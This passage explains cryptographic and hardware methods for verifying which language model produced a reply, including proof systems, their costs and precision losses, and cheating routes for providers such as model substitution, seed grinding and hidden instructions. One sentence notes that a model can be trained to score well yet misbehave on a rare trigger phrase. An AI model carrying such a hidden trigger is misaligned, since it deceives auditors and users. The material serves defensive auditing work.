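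The sum that checks the lookups can also wrap around. The proof adds one fraction for each lookup. Modulo 101, for example, 101 copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so an operator could hide a false lookup by repeating it 101 times. Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times the prime. Solberg splits them into 726 groups of at most 2^30 lookups and checks each group separately.

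The prime is also too small for safe random challenges, because false claims would pass the check too often. Sable therefore draws its challenges from larger fields built on the prime, with at least 2^124 elements. FlashProve works modulo a 64-bit prime, so its sums can grow much larger before they wrap around.

### Commitments made from hashes

zkLLM commits to a model with elliptic-curve points. FlashProve and Sable use hashes, which GPUs compute quickly, and Reed–Solomon codes, which were originally a way of correcting errors in stored or transmitted data.

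Take the weights 3 and 2 again and treat them as the line 3 + 2x modulo 101. The server computes its values at four points, twice as many as there are weights:

| Point | 1 | 100 | 10 | 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 1 | 23 | 84 |

The server hashes the first two values together, hashes the last two together, and publishes a hash of the two hashes. This structure is a Merkle tree. The server can later reveal one pair along with the hash of the other, and anyone can check that the pair matches the published hash.

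In the sum-check for the neuron, the client needed the combination −9 × 3 + 10 × 2 = −7 of the two weights. To test the server's claim of −7, the client picks one of the two pairs of values at random. If it picks the second pair, 23 and 84, half the sum is 107/2, which is 3 modulo 101, and half the difference divided by the point 10 is 2. The first pair gives the same two numbers, so either pair leads the client to −7. A server that claimed −6 would fail whichever pair the client opened. If the operator had altered one of the four values before publishing the hash, the client would notice only if it opened the pair containing that value, which happens half the time.

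Real columns hold up to about eight million weights. The server halves a column repeatedly, using a new random challenge and publishing a hash each time. The client checks the halvings at random places, 153 of them in Sable's proofs. A false claim passes each check with probability at most about 0.72, so it passes all of them with probability at most about 2^−73. The challenges come from a hash, so an operator could retry in private until a false claim passes. Each attempt at the 153 places therefore requires about a billion extra hash computations, which lowers the effective soundness error to about 2^−103. An operator who can compute 2^60 hashes has at most about a 2^−43 chance of passing off a false answer.

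Neither system relies on secret values that someone has to generate and then delete, as Pinocchio does.

### FlashProve, from the weights to the client

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two ways a client might get an answer from the wrong model. A routing service might substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might alter the tokens on their way out. Anthropic also suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

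The test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts. In every second layer, a router sends each token to only a few of many alternative sub-networks, so the model uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token. The FlashProve team started from a 4-bit release of the weights and turned the model into an integer function, with lookup tables for the steps that are not additions or multiplications.

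The provider first commits to the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, so it adds negligible work per request. The client downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment. For each request, the server runs the integer model over the text, loading the weights one layer-sized segment at a time, and produces a proof that hides the weights. One GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough, though the host computer also needs about 290 gigabytes of memory.

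On one Nvidia H100 with 24 processor cores, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second. It reaches this speed by proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, which takes nearly four minutes. Each proof is about 18.78 megabytes, and the client checks it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or about 21 seconds on one. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving of the same model on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

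Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, also describes the work as "intermediate progress", which is more accurate than the headline. Solberg points out that, by default, a proof checks only one token, the one the model scores highest after the 1,024-token text. Checking every token of a 300-token answer would require 300 proofs, which would take up 5.6 gigabytes and need about an hour and a half to check. If only the last token is proved, an operator could write the answer with a cheaper model and run the advertised one just for the proof. The client would notice only if the two models chose different final tokens.

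FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer, but against a looser rule than requiring each token to have the highest score. It does not check random sampling, which most chat services use to choose tokens. It also cannot detect that an operator cut an answer short, because the proof for the shorter answer is valid too.

### Sable proves whole replies

A Sable proof covers every generated token with a single pass over the prompt and the finished reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea. According to the paper, a proof that repeated the generation token by token would grow with the square of the length, or else need a compute-heavy model of the computer's memory inside the proof.

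Solberg also makes random sampling provable. Suppose the model gives three tokens the weights 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10. The first token gets the numbers 0 to 4, the second 5 to 7 and the third 8 and 9. If the random number for this position is 0.62, the server multiplies it by 10 and rounds down to 6, so it must pick the second token. The random numbers come from a seed, which is a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the settings and a random number that the client sends. The operator therefore cannot choose a seed that favours a particular answer. The proof also shows that the reply ended at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length, so a shortened answer fails verification.

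A full record of the computation for 16,384 tokens would take several terabytes. Sable's prover keeps only the numbers passed between layers and recomputes the rest when it needs them. It runs the model forwards once, committing to each layer in turn, and then proves the layers in reverse order. This way, a proof for 4,096 tokens uses at most 37 gibibytes (GiB) of GPU memory.

Solberg timed Sable on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32.5 billion parameters:

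| Text | Proving time | Proof size | Checking on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| One text of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

Four texts take less than three times as long as one, because they share the work on the weights. One long text takes longer than four short ones of the same total length, because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. Proofs for the models that Solberg tried ranged from 106 to 477 mebibytes (MiB).

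The proofs are this large because the client has to see every column of committed numbers at each of the 153 random places. The proof for the 4,096-token text has about 32,600 columns, and the opened values alone take 76 MiB. Solberg plans to add a second proof that the long check succeeded, and the client would check that proof instead. Proving the hash computations in the long check would add about 6% to the proving time, but Solberg has not yet built the other parts of the second proof.

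Sable is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs leak information about the model's weights. In the example above, anyone who sees one pair of opened values can recover both weights. With millions of weights in a column, each proof reveals only a small part, but different proofs reveal different parts, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could work out every weight in the model. One GPU could produce that many 4,096-token proofs in about three weeks. A company that used Sable with a secret model would therefore give the model away, but this leak does no harm if the model is already public. Batching several customers' texts into one proof would also leak one customer's data to another, since whoever checks the proof needs all the texts.

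### What the proofs cost now

Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference for Qwen2.5-32B. The baseline is Solberg's own engine for the integer model, which takes 1.86 seconds to read a 4,080-token prompt and write 16 tokens. Ordinary serving in an 8-bit floating-point format takes just over a second, and proving takes about 90 times as long as that. This ratio is close to FlashProve's 72 to 94 and is the fairer one for a provider deciding whether to offer proofs. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, the proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, while ordinary serving of the same request costs less than a tenth of a cent.

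| | Parameters used per token | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Checking time | Tokens of the reply checked | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16 billion of 401 billion | 110 | 18.78 MB | 17 s | One by default | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | All | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion of 30.5 billion | 48 | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | All | No |
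| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 2.9 | – | 1 to 3.7 s | All | Yes |

The speeds were measured on different machines, and those for FlashProve and Sable count prompt tokens as well as reply tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts like Maverick, and here Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve for each parameter that a token uses. Solberg attributes part of the difference to work that does not shrink when fewer experts run, such as attention and the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights. FlashProve also benefits from shorter texts, because attention is a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens.

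Gailly and colleagues also proved Google's Gemma 3, at 86 tokens per minute, and they report speeds 20 to 60 times those of earlier systems. They reached 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. DeepProve's proofs are quick to check and cover the whole reply, but GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

### What the integer models lose

A client who gets a valid proof knows that the integer model produced the answer, but this model is slightly worse than the original. Solberg measured the difference by running both models on the same texts. The "changed choice" column shows how often the two models' highest-scoring next tokens differ on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

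| Version | Changed choice | Increase in perplexity | MMLU, original and converted | GSM8K, original and converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary 8-bit | 4.5% | 0.7% | 83.2%, 83.0% | 88.6%, 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable | 13.7% | 8.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Sable | 17.6% | 6.6% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable | 11.3% | 1.9% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

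The loss on the two tests is small, at most 1.7 points, but the changed choices matter more. If about one choice in seven differs, a reply from the integer model will typically differ from the original model's reply within about the first ten tokens, even if both replies are good. A client therefore could not use a Sable proof to check a reply from the original model.

zkLLM's conversion of Llama 2 raised perplexity by only about 0.1%, but it used 16-bit numbers where Sable mostly uses 8-bit ones. Solberg traced about a third of the loss on Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit numbers that attention uses to compare tokens. Using 12 bits there would remove that part, but Solberg estimates that it would make proofs 1.3 times as slow for 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as slow for 16,384. Greater precision in softmax made no difference. Most of the remaining loss comes from steps that Solberg did not vary, probably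 including the 8-bit inputs to the matrix products.

FlashProve's integer model gives a different highest-scoring token from the original model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These rates look better than Sable's, but the models and texts differ. FlashProve includes no tests like MMLU, so the effect of these changes on answer quality is unclear.

### Checking samples of the real computation

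Liang Song, an independent researcher, argues in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that the integer model is the main flaw in these systems. According to Song, providers do not run such a model in practice, and an honest provider who serves the original model will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. This failure can itself leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the hidden numbers inside the model.

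In Song's design, the provider serves the model in ordinary floating point and records the intermediate results. Afterwards, the prover commits to the record and selects random blocks of the computation. For each block, it recomputes the result inside the proof from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output lies within the rounding error that the provider's commitment allows. Errors do not build up across layers because every block starts from recorded inputs. Song tested the error limits on five models, and none of the 1.85 million honestly computed matrix and expert blocks failed.

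The guarantee is weaker because the proof only limits how much of the computation can be wrong. By default, that limit is one half. The prover draws 105 random samples from each of three pools of work. If half of a pool is wrong, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2^−105, so an operator who retries 2^64 times has about a 2^−41 chance of success. But an operator who falsifies 49% of the work or 49% of the tokens may pass every time. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, and 6.6 times as much computation for proving.

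Song considers the default good enough against the ways providers would save money, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes all its blocks wrong. The default would not stop an operator from changing a few words of an answer. Proving is also slow for now. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only about 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU. The 8 MiB proof used 153 samples and random numbers supplied from outside.

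### What the Lean proofs cover

The protocols in these systems are complicated enough that a mistake in the mathematics could go unnoticed for years. The FlashProve team therefore wrote its main proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The team proved that the protocol accepts honest proofs, that it rejects false claims except with a tiny probability, and that the proof it produces reveals nothing about the weights.

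The team also wrote a program in Lean that checks FlashProve's proofs, and showed that it accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. It runs slowly, so clients would normally use a faster program in C++. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but the C++ program has no formal proof of correctness, so a bug could make it accept a false proof that the tests missed.

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. A person still has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express what the paper means, and the team supplies an interactive tool to help. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally checked. A bug there could not make a false claim pass a correct check, because the soundness theorem holds however the prover behaves. It could, however, leak the weights, because hiding them depends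 on the prover working correctly.

Song's system has 696 Lean declarations, none of which contains "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. They cover the soundness of each round and the random sampling of tokens, but Song lists as an open problem the argument that the fastest version of the prover hides the provider's secrets.

Solberg proved Sable's soundness on paper only. One step, concerning the hash-based commitment, combines several published techniques, and Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers this exact combination. Solberg estimates the error from this step at about 2^−160, far below the 2^−103 for the whole proof, so a modest mistake in the estimate would not matter.

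## What an accepted proof does not establish

A sound protocol with bug-free code guarantees only the statement it proves. For a language model, that statement is usually that weights matching a published commitment produce a given reply from a given prompt. The proof alone does not establish that the reply is correct or that the weights belong to the model the client paid for.

### The weights behind the commitment

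When the weights are secret, the client knows the architecture and the commitment but can't see the committed weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider can commit to weights that match the size of a large advertised model and produce valid proofs while doing only as much computation as a much smaller model needs. This doesn't break the proof systems, because the statement they prove doesn't include the amount of computation. Gong and colleagues considered requiring further proofs about the structure of the weights, but these would take a lot of computation and still would not rule out every such model.

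Open weights solve this problem, because anyone can download them, recompute the commitment and compare. For Sable, Solberg uses a public registry that lists the commitment to the weights and a single hash of all the other constants, such as the scale factors and lookup tables. The client must never take either value from the server. A server that supplied its own ReLU table could make the right weights compute a different function.

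Solberg's soundness proof also assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, because larger weights could make sums wrap around the prime. Anyone can check the range of open weights, but for secret weights the provider would have to prove it once for each model it releases.

A developer that wants to keep its weights secret can show them to an outside evaluator instead of publishing them. The evaluator tests the model, computes the commitment from the same weights, and signs the commitment together with the test results. A client then compares the signed commitment with the one in the proof it receives. One evaluation serves every client, but clients must trust the evaluator, and the signature covers only what the evaluator tested.

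### Proofs about training

A provider could also prove where its weights came from. A proof of training shows that a committed model is the result of running a declared training algorithm on committed data, which would exclude weights that someone constructed by hand. This takes far more computation than proving a reply, because each training step runs the network, works out how to adjust every weight, and then updates them all. The earliest practical system, zkPoT (2023), handles only logistic regression, a model that computes a single weighted sum. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare it with three later systems and their own:

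| System | Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Committing | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | A training run | 3,690 s | 600 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | A training run with a privacy guarantee | Part of proving | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One training step | Part of proving | 328 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | One training step | 218 s | 882 s |
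| zkLLMPoT | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation | 138 to 206 s | 41 to 59 s |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 10,000 training steps would take 102 days for a network with a tiny fraction of a language model's parameters. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving every step is impractical for language models with current techniques.

Although its name stands for proof of training, their own system instead proves how well a finished model does on a test that an auditor sets. The auditor first chooses a measure of performance and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then runs the committed model on the texts and proves the score.

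The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss would be 1.39. In published experiments, further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who set the limit at 1.1 would accept the retrained model and reject the original. Choosing the limit for a new task requires trial runs on similar data.

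A proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 MiB, and the auditor checks one in less than half a second. Liang and colleagues estimated these times by measuring each kind of operation separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the results, so a complete proof of a real model may take longer.

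With this approach, a client learns nothing about how the trainer made the model or what data it used. A small model with a good score passes, even if the provider advertises it as a large one. For a client who cares more about quality than size, the score is probably more useful than knowing the size. But a maker can train a model to score well on average and still behave badly when a rare phrase appears in its input, and the auditor's texts are unlikely to contain that phrase.

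*ZKPROV* (2025) addresses which data a developer used. It links a commitment to the model's parameters with signed information about an authorised data set, without proving each training step or revealing the data.

### Whether the input is true

A commitment stops a party from changing its data later, but does not show that the data is correct. In the drug-use example, the first health centre committed to the patient's questionnaire value, 7, by publishing 348. If a clerk had typed 9 by mistake, or the centre had chosen 9 to get a different prediction, the centre would have published a commitment to 9, and the proof would have been just as valid. Security against malicious parties does not prevent this, because every definition so far lets a corrupt party choose its own input.

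One remedy is for whoever produced the data to sign it. Suppose a testing company scores the questionnaires. It computes the commitment 348, signs it together with the patient's number and the date, and gives the centre the signature, the score 7 and the random number 4 that open the commitment. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public key, and the proof already shows that the servers used the value inside 348, so the centre can't change the score without the company's signing key.

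The company signs the commitment instead of the score, so checking the signature doesn't reveal the score or add anything to the circuit. If the company signed the score itself, the servers would have to verify the signature inside the proof to keep the score secret, which could take more gates than the whole 40-neuron network.

The patient's number and the date are included to stop the centre from entering a genuine signed score that belongs to somebody else or is ten years old. But if the centre holds signed scores from two visits, it can still enter whichever gives the prediction it prefers, unless the rules require the latest one. The signature also shows only who vouched for the score, which may be wrong because the patient lied on the questionnaire or the company scored it incorrectly.

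When a language model uses a search tool, an accepted proof can cover what the model did with each search result, but the provider could have invented the result. Song lists the truth of tool outputs among the things that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee. If websites signed their pages, a client could at least confirm that the text came from the site named in the reply.

### Replies, random numbers and replays

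A dishonest provider can exploit anything that the proved statement leaves out. The statement in Solberg's system contains the weight commitment, the rules for choosing tokens and stopping, the prompt, the reply, and a nonce, which is a random number picked by the client.

Without the stopping rule, a server could shorten "This drug is safe unless you take warfarin" to "This drug is safe" and still attach a valid proof.

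The proven statement has to cover sampling too, or the operator can choose any token to which the model gives appreciable probability. If a model recommends a certain product in one reply out of ten, an operator who picks the random seed could try about ten seeds, keep a reply with the recommendation, and produce a valid proof that the model wrote it. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed partly from the client's nonce.

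The operator can still refuse to answer until a new nonce produces the reply he wants, which in this example would take nine refusals on average. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send a nonce only after the server has committed to answering. Song's design uses one nonce from the client and another from the provider. Song accepts that a provider could try several nonces of its own, since it would still have to do the full computation.

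Nonces also stop replays. Without a nonce, a server could send one client's reply and proof to the next client who asks the same prompt, and the proof would still be valid. If the statement includes a new nonce that the client picks at random, the old proof is for a different statement and fails. Solberg uses 256-bit nonces, so two clients will practically never pick the same one. When the model always chooses its highest-scoring token, the reply doesn't depend on the nonce, so a replay does no harm.

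Many chat services add hidden instructions before the client's prompt. Sable's client converts the text to tokens itself and must see everything the model read, so it rejects a proof whose input includes hidden instructions. Song lets the provider keep its instructions secret but requires it to commit to them. The client then knows that the provider used the instructions it committed to, but not whether they favour the provider's own products.

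A server may also have a technical excuse for not giving a proof, because Sable's integer model has no defined result if certain numbers leave their permitted ranges. Solberg ran Qwen2.5-32B on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and on 160 sequences meant to provoke such a failure, and no failure occurred. Someone who knows the weights might still find an input that causes one. If the weights are open, a client can check the excuse by running the integer model.

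### Certificates that rounding makes false

Some proofs concern a model's behaviour on a range of inputs instead of a single reply. A robustness certificate, for example, is a proof that no small change to an image alters the predicted class. A program can make one with interval analysis, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 1.5 and 1.7 and its weight is 0.2, their product lies between 0.30 and 0.34.

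Suppose a score is the sum of three such products, and the certificate must show that the score never exceeds 1. The claim is false, because the score can be as high as 1.02, when each product is 0.34. But a system that keeps one decimal place rounds each 0.34 to 0.3, finds a maximum of 0.9 and issues the certificate. A proof of this calculation would be valid, because every step follows the rules of the rounded arithmetic.

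*Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) points out that earlier zero-knowledge protocols for certifying networks overlooked this problem. The certification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, while the proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, which loses even more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic.

A sound interval analysis always rounds upper limits up and lower limits down. In the example, each 0.34 becomes 0.4, the maximum becomes 1.2, and the system issues no certificate. *Azkaban* performs sound interval analysis inside the proof, including for sums of products and divisions. Baluta and colleagues report that it is up to about 100 times faster than the best earlier protocol for certifying individual fairness, and they believe it is the first to provide zero-knowledge certificates of robustness.

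Careful rounding can also reject true claims. If each product were at most 0.32, the true maximum would be 0.96, but the rounded maximum would still be 1.2. Keeping more decimal places makes this less common.

The opposite problem arises when a proof has to tolerate rounding. Song's system checks ordinary floating-point inference, so it must accept any result within the normal rounding error. A provider could save work by ignoring earlier tokens with very small attention weights, because the output would stay within that error. Song estimated that, on a model with 4 billion parameters, this could save at most 12 to 15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking one more intermediate quantity reduced these figures to 6 to 8% and 19 to 37%.

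### Flaws in the proof systems

The proof system itself can also fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the Fiat–Shamir transform can make layer-by-layer proofs unsound, whichever hash function the system uses. They designed a circuit that computes the proof system's own hash. The circuit can therefore compute the challenge and adjust its values to suit it, which lets the prover produce a valid proof of a false result. This attack would fail if a live client chose the challenge at random, because no circuit could compute it in advance.

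An ordinary neural network does not compute the proof system's hash, so this attack doesn't apply directly to the systems described so far. But the soundness bounds of the non-interactive systems, including Sable, depend on the assumption that the hash behaves like a random function, and the 2025 result shows that this can fail for a realistic protocol. A client should therefore accept proofs only for circuits that it or someone it trusts has examined.

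Programming mistakes are a more ordinary danger. Stefanos Chaliasos and others surveyed 141 known vulnerabilities in SNARK systems in 2024 and found that most were in the circuits, typically because a necessary check was missing. In the ReLU proof that splits a number into bits, the neuron's sum was −3, and the three digits had to represent −3 + 4 = 1. If the programmer forgot to require that the last digit be 0 or 1, an operator could supply 1, 0 and 98 as the digits, because 4 + 0 + 98 is 102, which is 1 modulo 101. The leading digit would then be 1, and the circuit would accept −3 as the output instead of 0. This works every time, in a field of any size. As Kim notes, a missing check lets a protocol prove a weaker statement than its designers intended.

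One way to reduce such risks is to rely only on proven bounds. Sable's 153 random checks come from a proven bound on how often a bad column can pass, although unproven conjectures would have allowed fewer checks and a shorter proof. Solberg also worked out the effect of smaller choices, such as how Sable picks the random multipliers it uses to merge several numbers into one before a lookup. Taking the multipliers for seven numbers from the powers of a single random number, as many systems do, would lose about 2.6 bits of security, so Sable draws a separate random multiplier for each number.

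Researchers can also have a computer check the proofs of soundness, as the FlashProve team did in Lean, but the computer may not check every step. Kim used Isabelle, a program similar to Lean, to check a bound for layer-by-layer proofs. The bound concerns a slightly different polynomial from the one the verifier evaluates, and Kim proves the last step on paper. Kim also describes a project that addresses missing checks in circuits by proving in Lean that each compiled circuit enforces the checks assigned to it. Another project proves that a non-interactive verifier is sound but assumes the circuit is correct.

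The checking program can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, refers to a soundness bug in Lean, the kind that could make Lean accept a false theorem. The post recommends extra tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI. This advice is relevant here because AI systems drafted Kim's paper proofs and wrote the Isabelle code.

A second, separately written verifier can catch mistakes in the first one's code. Song provides verifiers in Rust and Python, and a client who runs both will accept a false proof only if it passes both. But both follow the same specification, so a check missing from the specification will be missing from both.

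Solberg also tests Sable's verifier with invalid proofs, all of which it must reject. The test suite changes each message of a valid proof in turn, tries proofs made with the wrong weights, and forges values that exploit wrap-around. The tests use small models, such as one with two layers, and can find only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

### Correct computation and true answers

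Proof of which model wrote a reply is not evidence that the reply is true. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B answers 81.8% of the 14,042 questions in MMLU correctly, so a server running it could give wrong answers to more than 2,500 of them, each with a valid proof. Anthropic also warns that even a high-quality reply is not reliable evidence of which model wrote it.

The health centres' network misclassified about 53 of the 377 patients in its test set. With a proof attached to every prediction, the centres would know that nobody had tampered with the results, but those predictions would still be wrong.

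## Cheaper checks and the trust they need, 2011 to 2026

A full proof of a language model's reply takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as the reply. Researchers have proposed checks that need much less computation, but most rely on an honest party, a trusted chip or a cheater with limited skill. Health centres whose hired servers may all collude need to know which of these checks still work.

### Two servers and a referee

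*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol in which a client pays several servers to run the same program. If the answers match, the client accepts. If they differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds which server is wrong by recomputing a tiny part of the program. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the model its name.

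Suppose the program has 1,024 steps, and each server can send the referee a hash of its memory after any step. The servers agree on the starting state but not on the final one, so some step must begin from a state that both accept and end in two different states. The referee finds it by repeatedly halving the disputed range. If the operator of server 2 cheats at step 700, the search goes like this:

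| Question | Hash after step | Servers' hashes | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 700 |

The referee takes the state after step 699, runs step 700 and rejects server 2's answer. Ten questions are enough because 2^10 is 1,024, and a program of a million steps would take 20. The operator can also lie during the search, but this only moves the dispute to another step. The honest server's hashes are always correct, so any state that both servers accept is correct, and the referee can run the disputed step from that state and detect the false result.

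*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to machine learning, where a single state can take up many gigabytes. Its referee first finds the training step at which two servers diverge, then the operation within that step, such as one matrix product. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Two honest servers must also produce identical bits, or they would accuse each other over rounding differences. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. With it, inference on Nvidia A100 chips took 58% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. Two servers using the library therefore do three to four times as much work as one server without it. The library supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while providers usually serve large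 models at lower precision on several GPUs, so the real overhead would probably be higher.

The method fails if both operators agree on a false result, because their final hashes match and the referee never recomputes anything. If they submit different false results, the referee rejects one and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the client ends up with an incorrect output whenever all the servers are dishonest.

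Refereed delegation, like security with abort, depends on one honest server. Every server reads the data, but the honest server can deliver the answer alone, so dishonest servers cannot block it.

*Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes to break up collusion between two servers by paying a large reward to one that betrays the other and tells the truth. That may work if rival companies run the servers, but not if both belong to the same owner.

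### Deposits and challenges

Running every computation twice is wasteful if servers rarely cheat. *opML* (2024) describes a scheme in which one server posts its result on a blockchain, and anyone may recompute it and object. An objection starts a search like the one above, and a program on the blockchain runs the disputed step. One honest validator who checks the result is enough to enforce the correct answer. The scheme takes about as much computation as ordinary inference, but the client must wait out a challenge period, typically seven days according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025). Challengers also need the full record of the computation, which can expose the client's prompt.

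Deposits give people a financial reason to be honest. In *TAO* (2025), both the server and the challenger put down money. A successful challenger earns more than the challenge cost, but challengers earn nothing while everyone is honest, so the scheme adds random audits. If challenges and audits together check 5% of results and miss one in a thousand of the false results they check, they catch 4.995% of all false results. Cheating then loses money on average only if the deposit is at least about 20 times what the operator gains from a false result. Somebody who stands to gain more than about a twentieth of the deposit from changing one patient's prediction would still have a financial reason to cheat.

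Other schemes use a committee to check results. *VeriLLM* (2025) has a small random committee recompute each result, and acknowledges that an adversary with a modest share of the network could occasionally control a committee. For example, if one machine in five is corrupt, about 5.8% of five-member committees have a corrupt majority. In *EigenAI* (2026), a supermajority of the committee, such as two thirds weighted by deposits, must agree to confirm or overturn a disputed result. Committee members recompute the result inside secure hardware and compare it byte for byte with the disputed one.

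All of these schemes accept a false result if everyone who could object colludes. Deposits only make this collusion more expensive.

### Trusted hardware

Secure hardware lets a client rely on a chip instead of an honest operator. The processor sets aside an isolated area of encrypted memory, called an enclave, which even the machine's administrator is not supposed to read or alter. The manufacturer gives each chip a signing key. When a program starts in the enclave, the processor hashes its code and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains this hash and can include a hash of the program's output. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the code's hash with that of the software it expects. If that software also adds a hash of the weights it loads, the client can tell which model ran.

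Inference in an enclave runs at close to ordinary speed and hides the prompt from the operator. It is the only method in this section that would protect the patient's record from colluding operators, because they could not get the chip's keys by pooling what they know.

An attestation only identifies the program that a genuine chip loaded. The program may have bugs, and the client has to trust the chip for everything else. Solberg contrasts this reliance on hardware with proofs, which depend only on cryptographic assumptions. The client must trust the manufacturer not to certify a fake chip, whether by choice or under a government order. It must also trust everyone who can open the machine's case, including the operator it suspects.

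Attacks in 2025 and 2026 showed that this is a real concern. Researchers kept finding flaws that attackers could exploit through software, and manufacturers generally fixed them with updates. Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 several academic groups connected inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory to read or replay protected data. Many server chips encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, so an attacker can recognise repeated values. Some of the groups extracted signing keys. With such a key, an operator could run any program on an ordinary computer and sign an attestation for a different program. Intel and AMD say that their products are not designed to withstand such physical access, and changing the memory encryption would require new chips.

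### Fingerprints of the computation

A checker who has the weights can rerun the model on the finished reply. This takes much less time than generating the reply, because a single pass covers the whole text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports a speedup of up to 100 times.

Results from different GPUs won't match exactly, because GPUs round differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares only the numbers that rounding affects least. Every 32 tokens, the server picks the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last hidden layer and encodes them and their positions in a polynomial, which produces a 258-byte fingerprint.

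Computers store a number such as 6.5 as 1.625 × 2^2, with an exponent of 2 and a fraction, or mantissa, of 0.625. A common 16-bit format for language models stores that fraction as 80/128. If the checker gets 6.53125 instead, the exponent is the same and the mantissa is 81/128, which is close enough to accept. The checker rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of its 128 exponents differ, or if the differences between mantissas, counted in 128ths, have a mean above 10 or a median above 8.

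| What the server did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other GPUs or with other attention software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

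Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cheats, but they chose the thresholds after looking at these error statistics, so a test on new data would be stronger evidence.

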